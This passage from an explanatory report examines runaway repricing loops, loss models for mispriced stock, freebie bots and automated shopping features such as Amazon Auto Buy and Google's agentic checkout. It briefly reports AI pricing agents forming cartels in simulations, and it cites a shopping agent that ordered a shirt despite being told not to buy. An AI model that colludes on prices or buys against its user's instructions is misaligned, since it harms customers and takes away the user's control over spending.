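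Opus 4.8 earned much more in the single-player version when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High". Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to condense its records more often and forgot more.

An agent that only sometimes notices an absurd price could still stop many runaway loops. Suppose one of the fly book's sellers had used an agent with a 10 percent chance each round of noticing and correcting an absurd price. The price would have taken about 31 rounds to climb from $1,000 to the $1.73 million that Eisen's laboratory first saw, and the agent would have had a 0.9³¹, or about 4 percent, chance of missing it every time.

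That calculation assumes that each round is an independent chance to notice. The frozen Gemini markets suggest that the rounds are not independent, because an agent that has written down that the market is stable will read that note before it sets the next price. An owner might get more independent checks by having a second model review each price without seeing the first one's notes, or by setting a price ceiling, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing.

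The type of product probably matters too. Lee's agents sold an unnamed item in invented units, so they could not use knowledge of what it should cost. Vending-Bench agents sell familiar drinks and snacks, and the cartel prices in its reports, from $2.15 to $3.00, would not surprise a customer. An out-of-print book falls in between, since a model may be able to estimate roughly what textbooks cost but not what a rare one is worth.

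### From simulations to real markets

Most of these markets have two to four sellers and simulated customers who follow simple rules. The models also change faster than researchers can study them. GPT-4 is several generations old, and Andon Labs' results on cartels reversed between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which came out within months of each other. The experiments show that such agents can get into price wars and form cartels, but how often they do so in one experiment doesn't reliably predict how the next model will behave.

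Tests outside simulations have not covered the most relevant case, in which independently operated agents compete as sellers. Anthropic's Project Vend put an agent in charge of a small real shop, but its customers were people and it had no competing seller. In Project Deal, the agents had many owners, but all were colleagues at one company using versions of the same model.

Anthropic, Andon Labs, Microsoft and the pricing studies report no real incident in which language-model agents with different owners drove a price out of control. One could have happened and gone unreported, since even the price spiral of *The Making of a Fly* was discovered only by chance.

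## Why the early spirals did little harm, and whether automated buyers change that

As far as anyone knows, the fly book's two sellers lost at most a sale when its price climbed to $23.7 million. The 1p prices of December 2014 cost some sellers tens of thousands of pounds in one evening. The 2014 fault was faster and hit far more products, but the direction of the error mattered at least as much, because people refuse a price that is far too high and hurry to accept one that is far too low.

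### What protected buyers in 2011

A seller can ask $23.7 million for a book, but money changes hands only if a buyer agrees. An absurdly high price therefore normally harms only the seller, whose copy goes unsold. But a seller who lists a low price has in effect agreed to the sale in advance, so the first people to click get the goods.

The buyers in 2011 were also people. Any biologist would have known that $23.7 million was the wrong price, and an ordinary credit card would not have covered it. Common sense protects buyers less well while a price is still climbing, because the price can be too high without being obviously absurd. Suppose the fly book started at $134.97 and a lecturer who needed it would have paid up to $500. At the book's loop gain of 1.2684, the price took about five and a half days to rise from one to the other. With a round every 15 minutes instead of once a day, the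 same rise would have taken less than an hour and a half. In this respect, a fast upward spiral is safer for buyers than a slow one, because it spends less time at prices that somebody might pay.

However low a price falls, it still attracts buyers. In 2014, people boasted on Twitter and Facebook of the hundreds of bargains they had ordered, including things they said they did not need, according to The Conversation's *Amazon price glitch: to buy or not to buy, that is the moral question*. In July 2026, customers of the Texas supermarket chain H-E-B discovered that some online orders were free, and the rush ended only when the company suspended its online services, according to IBTimes UK's *H-E-B Free Grocery Glitch Sparks Chaos After Shoppers Cash In* (2026). A month later, an error cut alcohol prices by 80 percent at the Australian supermarket Coles, and the resulting rush brought down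 its website and app, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Coles Website, App Crash After Viral Alcohol Pricing Glitch* (2026).

The fly book's page also offered cheap used copies, so a reader who only wanted the text could ignore the two new ones. Such copies protect buyers only until they sell out. When the error is a low price, comparison shopping hurts the seller, because the mispriced offer is the cheapest on the page.

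Delivery takes time, which gives both sides a chance to cancel. A buyer who has paid too much has good reason to do so. If the price was too low, only the seller has a reason to cancel, and sellers who used Fulfilment by Amazon (FBA) often could not.

Finally, each loop involved a single product. That was partly luck, because booksellers apply one pricing rule to thousands of titles. If profnath and bordeebook had both listed 1,000 scarce books under the same rules, every price would have grown by 27 percent a round, and people would have refused to buy any of the books. But if the gain had been below 1 and neither seller had set price floors, every price would have fallen to a cent, and the losses would have grown with the number of titles.

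### A simple model of the loss

Suppose an error puts a price far below cost. Let *S* be the number of units in stock, *r* the number that buyers order per minute, and *T* the number of minutes until somebody stops the sales. Then

units lost = the smaller of *S* and *r* × *T*

loss = units lost × (cost + fees − price)

Here the cost is what the seller paid for each unit. Orders that the seller or platform cancels before shipping don't count as lost units.

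In an invented example, a shop has 500 toys in Amazon's warehouse. Each toy cost the shop £8, and Amazon charges £2 in fees per sale. If a fault sets the price at 1p, the shop loses £9.99 on every toy it sells.

| Buyers | Toys ordered per minute | Loss if sales stop after 60 minutes | Loss if sales stop after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shoppers | 2 | £1,199 (120 toys) | £100 (10 toys) |
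| Members of a bargain forum | 20 | £4,995 (500 toys) | £999 (100 toys) |
| Buying bots | 200 | £4,995 (500 toys) | £4,995 (500 toys) |

If only ordinary shoppers find the toys, stopping the sales in 5 minutes instead of 60 cuts the loss by more than 90 percent. It makes no difference if the bots find them, because they buy all the stock in two and a half minutes. Chen and colleagues found that a new price could take 15 minutes to reach all of Amazon's systems, so even a seller who spots the error at once may be too late to stop the bots, and only the amount of stock would then limit the loss.

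The ordering rates in the table are invented, but the middle one is realistic, since the mattress seller hit by the 2014 fault received about 20 orders a minute. If most of those buyers were people, then people alone can empty a small shop within an hour, and faster buyers would not increase the loss. Automated buying makes the most difference when a fault is brief or few people hear about it. Appeagle's 15-minute fault in 2012 might have cost far more if bots had been watching all the affected listings.

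When a price is too high, buyers lose the difference between the price and what the goods are worth, multiplied by the number of units they buy. The loss on each unit has no upper limit, but the number of units bought falls to almost zero as the price becomes absurd. Automated buyers would make upward spirals more harmful only if some of them kept buying at prices that people refuse.

### Stock that vanished in minutes

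Two sellers on Amazon's British forum describe losing stock about as fast as the toy shop loses it to bots. Seller_mXZGABFmrYbBn sold 330 units within minutes at £19.99 instead of £199.99, in about 40 orders, some for as many as 30 units. Some of the buyers probably meant to resell, since few households need 30 units of a £200 product, but they could have placed those orders by hand.

The seller put the loss at £59,400, the full £180 reduction on every unit. The loss is lower in the model, which uses what the goods cost instead of what they might have sold for. If each unit cost £100 and incurred £10 in Amazon fees, the loss would be about £29,700.

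Other sellers doubted parts of this account. They had never heard of a glitch that moved a decimal point, and several suspected a typing error. One found no price drop for the product on the price-tracking site CamelCamelCamel and saw eight units still in stock. A tracker can miss a price that lasts only a few minutes. The remaining stock is harder to explain, unless some of it came from returns or cancelled orders.

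In the other case, Seller_m5CFZOyYOWL8C blamed bots for the 30 sales at £10 each. An account manager promised to cancel the orders, but 18 of them then shipped. Compared with selling at the full price of £599, those 18 account for about £10,600 of the £17,700 the seller feared losing.

People who replied offered explanations that don't involve bots. One seller pointed to bargain-hunting communities such as HUKD, with 2.6 million users, whose members watch Amazon around the clock. Another said shoppers with the product already in their baskets would be told about the price drop. The £10 price also probably lasted longer than the intended minute, since people put the delay in Amazon's systems at 15 minutes to over an hour. The 30 units seem to have sold in 30 separate orders, which looks more like individual shoppers than a reseller's bot, although a per-order limit could have produced the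 same pattern.

Neither case shows whether people or software did the buying. Software can also speed up a rush without buying anything. Product Hunt's *Sniper Syndicate* advertises a bot that watches Amazon, Walmart and other shops and alerts its members when it finds a pricing error of 80 percent or more. The members are people, but they arrive much sooner than they would by browsing.

### Bots that hunt for pricing errors

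There is better evidence that some bots complete such purchases. Kasada and Netacea, two companies that sell defences against bots, call them freebie bots. *How Freebie Bots Turn Scalping on its Head to Rip Off Retailers*, by Netacea's Alex McConnell, explains that they scan shops for any product priced below a chosen threshold, such as 80 percent off its regular price, and buy it automatically. Their users resell the goods at or near the normal price.

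Kasada's *Freebie Bots* reports that one community of bot users paid a total of $882 for almost 100,000 products, with a combined retail value of $3.4 million, in the month before Black Friday week in 2022. Over the holiday weekend, 610 people using a single bot against a single retailer got $500,000 worth of goods for $85.36, an average of about $820 worth of goods per person for 14 cents.

These figures probably overstate what pricing errors cost retailers. Kasada had an obvious interest in large numbers, measured the goods at retail value, and doesn't say how many orders the retailers later cancelled. Some of the prices may also have been deliberate. McConnell describes marketplace sellers who list part of their stock as free because they know bots will buy it. The sales push the product up the search results, and the sellers then charge 12 to 15 percent above the recommended price for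 the rest. The most popular purchases over the holiday weekend were dog collars, LED strips and dinosaur hand puppets, which are cheap goods that would suit this trick.

Repricers probably caused few of the errors. Even at one cent each, 100,000 products would have cost $1,000, so some must have been free, but a repricing war on Amazon stops at one cent. McConnell mentions placeholder pages that a retailer publishes by accident, and hidden products that a bot can find through the shop's data interface.

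However, the bots can act on a low price whatever its cause. According to Kasada, they mostly search for discounts of 70 to 100 percent. The 1p prices of 2014 would have qualified, as would the steepest falls caused by the false delivery charge, but not the smaller percentage falls it caused on more expensive goods. A bot might also miss a slow price war if it compares each price with a recent average that has been falling too.

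### Standing orders at a target price

Ordinary shoppers can use automated buying too. Shortly before Black Friday 2025, Amazon introduced Auto Buy in its shopping assistant, Rufus. A shopper can ask it to buy headphones at 30 percent off, or dumbbells when they fall to $25. According to Modern Retail's *Amazon's shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, the shopper confirms the price and ticks a box, after which the software checks every 30 minutes and buys without asking again. The feature is now part of Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's current assistant, which completes the order with the shopper's default payment method.

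Google announced a similar service on November 13, 2025, according to Digital Commerce 360's *Google debuts agentic checkout and AI Mode shopping features for the holidays* (2025). When a product reaches the chosen price, Google takes the extra step of asking the shopper to confirm the purchase, payment method and address. Its software then buys from the retailer's website, but Google cancels the attempt if the total has risen since the shopper confirmed it.

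| | Amazon Auto Buy | Google agentic checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Available to | US Prime members | US shoppers, at selected retailers |
| Shopper approves | Once, when setting the target | Again, when the product reaches the target |
| Highest price | The target | The total the shopper confirmed |
| Cancellation | Within 24 hours | Through the retailer |

ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts* adds that an Auto Buy request lasts up to six months. According to *Amazon Auto Buy feature*, a post on the bargain site Slickdeals, the feature covers only FBA goods, buys one unit of each item, and lets a shopper have up to 200 active requests at once.

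Neither service would have bought the fly book at $23.7 million unless a shopper had entered or confirmed a price that high. Auto Buy could, however, increase the damage from a sudden low price. Suppose a seller has 300 toys at $30, and 400 shoppers have set targets between $15 and $25. In a slow price war, the price reaches the targets one after another, and the seller gets roughly the target price for each toy. If a fault instead drops the price straight to one cent, it meets all 400 targets at once. If Auto Buy spreads its checks evenly over 30 minutes, a 15-minute fault would sell about 200 toys for a total of $2, without any further action by the shoppers. If the fault continued, the stock would run out after about 23 minutes.

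Modern Retail quotes fine print giving users "24 hours to cancel before it ships", but that does not help this seller, since few people would cancel a one-cent toy. If Amazon does hold these orders for a day, it could use that time to catch obvious errors, but none of the descriptions mentions such a check. Google's extra approval step would slow the rush but stop few of the purchases, because a shopper who wanted the toy at $15 will normally approve it at a cent.

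How much this matters depends on how many people leave such requests open. The analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas told Modern Retail at the launch that he wasn't sure how many shoppers would discover the feature. No seller seems to have publicly blamed either service for a loss.

Other tools react faster or buy more. eCommerce Fastlane's *Amazon Auto Buy vs Amazon Bots* (2026) promotes AmaBot, a program that reportedly checks each product every few seconds and lets its owner set the quantity and maximum price. BDO's *How Bot-to-Bot Commerce is Rewriting the Rules of Retail* imagines a single agent shopping for 50,000 households on Black Friday 2027. This is a consultancy's forecast, but such an agent could buy all of a seller's mispriced stock in one order.

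### When a high price would find a buyer

An upward spiral does harm only when a buyer doesn't compare the price with anything, as a restocking program could fail to do. Suppose an office's software reorders ten water filters whenever the supply runs low, always from the Featured Offer, and has a budget of $2,000 a month. The filters normally cost $20 each. If two repricers push the price to $200, the order costs $2,000 instead of $200, and the software is still within its budget. A limit on the price per filter would stop the order.

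No such purchase seems to be on record in ordinary retail. The closest case is Quoine's forced purchases of ether, which had no price limit. Amazon's restocking feature avoids the problem by putting the goods in a cart and leaving the shopper to check out.

If automated buyers without price limits became common, deliberate overpricing would probably do more harm than accidental spirals. A program that doesn't check prices may buy from the same seller every month, whereas a person who overpays once may never come back. The seller would then have a reason to keep a faulty pricing rule.

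A high asking price can also cause a loss when a program uses it to estimate what something is worth. Suppose a company buys used textbooks and automatically offers 30 percent of the lowest new price on Amazon. For a book that sells new at $100, it pays $30. If two repricers with a gain of 1.2 raise the new price for ten rounds, it reaches $619 and the company offers $186. Students would hurry to sell their copies to the company, much as shoppers hurried to buy at 1p. The company could lose money on every copy, even though nobody ever paid $619 for the book.

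An insurance program that looked up replacement costs could make the same mistake on a claim. Such programs would be safer if they used the prices of completed sales. But a rare book may have no recent sales, and a program that then fell back on asking prices would risk the same mistake in the cases where spirals are most likely to go unnoticed.

### Checks before and after the purchase

Automated buyers may well make high prices even less harmful than they were in 2011. Software can compare shops and apply a limit to every purchase without getting tired or hurried. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets a shopper set such limits in advance. According to *Agents of Commerce*, the shopper's instructions go into a digitally signed record called an intent mandate, which can specify the item, the timing and the highest price. Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help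 you shop* describes an agent that buys only if the purchase meets the shopper's conditions on brand, product and spending.

Such limits matter more as agents do more of the buying. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app can now pay through AP2 and sometimes leaves the final click to the user. Presumably the app makes that click itself otherwise.

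Price history provides another check. Amazon's assistant can show prices for the past 30, 90 or 365 days, and the longer records are better at exposing slow spirals. A price that rises by 1 percent a day doubles in about 70 days, but it stays only about 16 percent above its median for the past month. After a year, it is about six times its median for that year. The fly book's price peaked at about 35 times its level 15 days earlier, so even the 30-day record would have exposed it. But Amazon describes the history as something a shopper can ask for, so it may not protect someone who sets a target price without looking at it.

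An agent might also refuse an offer that looks suspicious. Experiments with language models give mixed evidence on whether they detect bad prices, and there seems to be no published test of shopping agents for this. Even a reliable agent would have little reason to refuse a low price, because it acts for the buyer, and a mattress at 1p is an excellent deal unless the listing is a scam.

Cancellation rights and payment records help only after the purchase. Auto Buy's 24-hour cancellation window is useful to a shopper who reads the notification, but people use these tools so that they don't have to keep checking. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to find a shirt for less than $30 without buying it, but orders one anyway. The retailer sees a valid authorization, perhaps given weeks earlier, but cannot see the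 instruction not to buy. AP2's records can help settle the dispute. The article argues that preventing such disputes would require other companies' systems to be able to enforce each task's limits and check them before each action. The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would generally require agents to keep real-time records, but these would also help mostly after the purchase.

| Safeguard | Acts before the purchase | Against a high price | Against a low price |
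|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's limit on the price of each item | Yes | Strong | None |
| Buyer's total budget | Yes | Caps the total | None |
| Buyer's approval of each purchase | Yes | Strong | Weak |
| Price history | If somebody checks it first | Strong, with a long enough record | Weak |
| Agent that refuses suspicious offers | Yes | Untested | Untested, probably weak |
| Buyer's right to cancel | No | Good, if the buyer notices | None |
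| Payment records | No | Useful in a dispute | Little |

The last column is weak because all of these safeguards serve the buyer. A seller who prices something too low can try to cancel the orders, and some online sellers do this with an apology and a small gift, but it can be risky. In November 2026 Turkey's Advertising Board fined a company 1,083,706 lira after it cancelled orders because of a "price error", according to TRT Haber's *'Fiyat hatası' gerekçesiyle iptal edilen siparişe 1 milyon TL ceza*. The orders were for chocolate hazelnut spread and laundry detergent. Bursada Bugün's *Fiyat hatası dediler, siparişleri iptal ettiler! Bakanlıktan ceza geldi* (2026) reported that the company had also said it delivered the goods, which the customer's documents contradicted. The fine therefore doesn't show that Turkish sellers can never cancel a mispriced order.

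Sellers can do more before the purchase. A price floor that Amazon enforces stops the sale if the floor is set correctly. A cap on the quantity per order reduces *r* in the loss model. With a cap of two, the 40 orders for the £199.99 product would have taken at most 80 units instead of 330. Bot operators can get around a cap with many accounts, and McConnell says they are experts at creating new ones.

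A seller can also keep less stock in Amazon's warehouses, which limits the loss however fast the buyers are. One seller who replied to the post about the £10 price said they would never let Amazon hold more than £5,000 to £10,000 worth of stock. But a seller who does this has to restock more often and is more likely to run out in a busy week.
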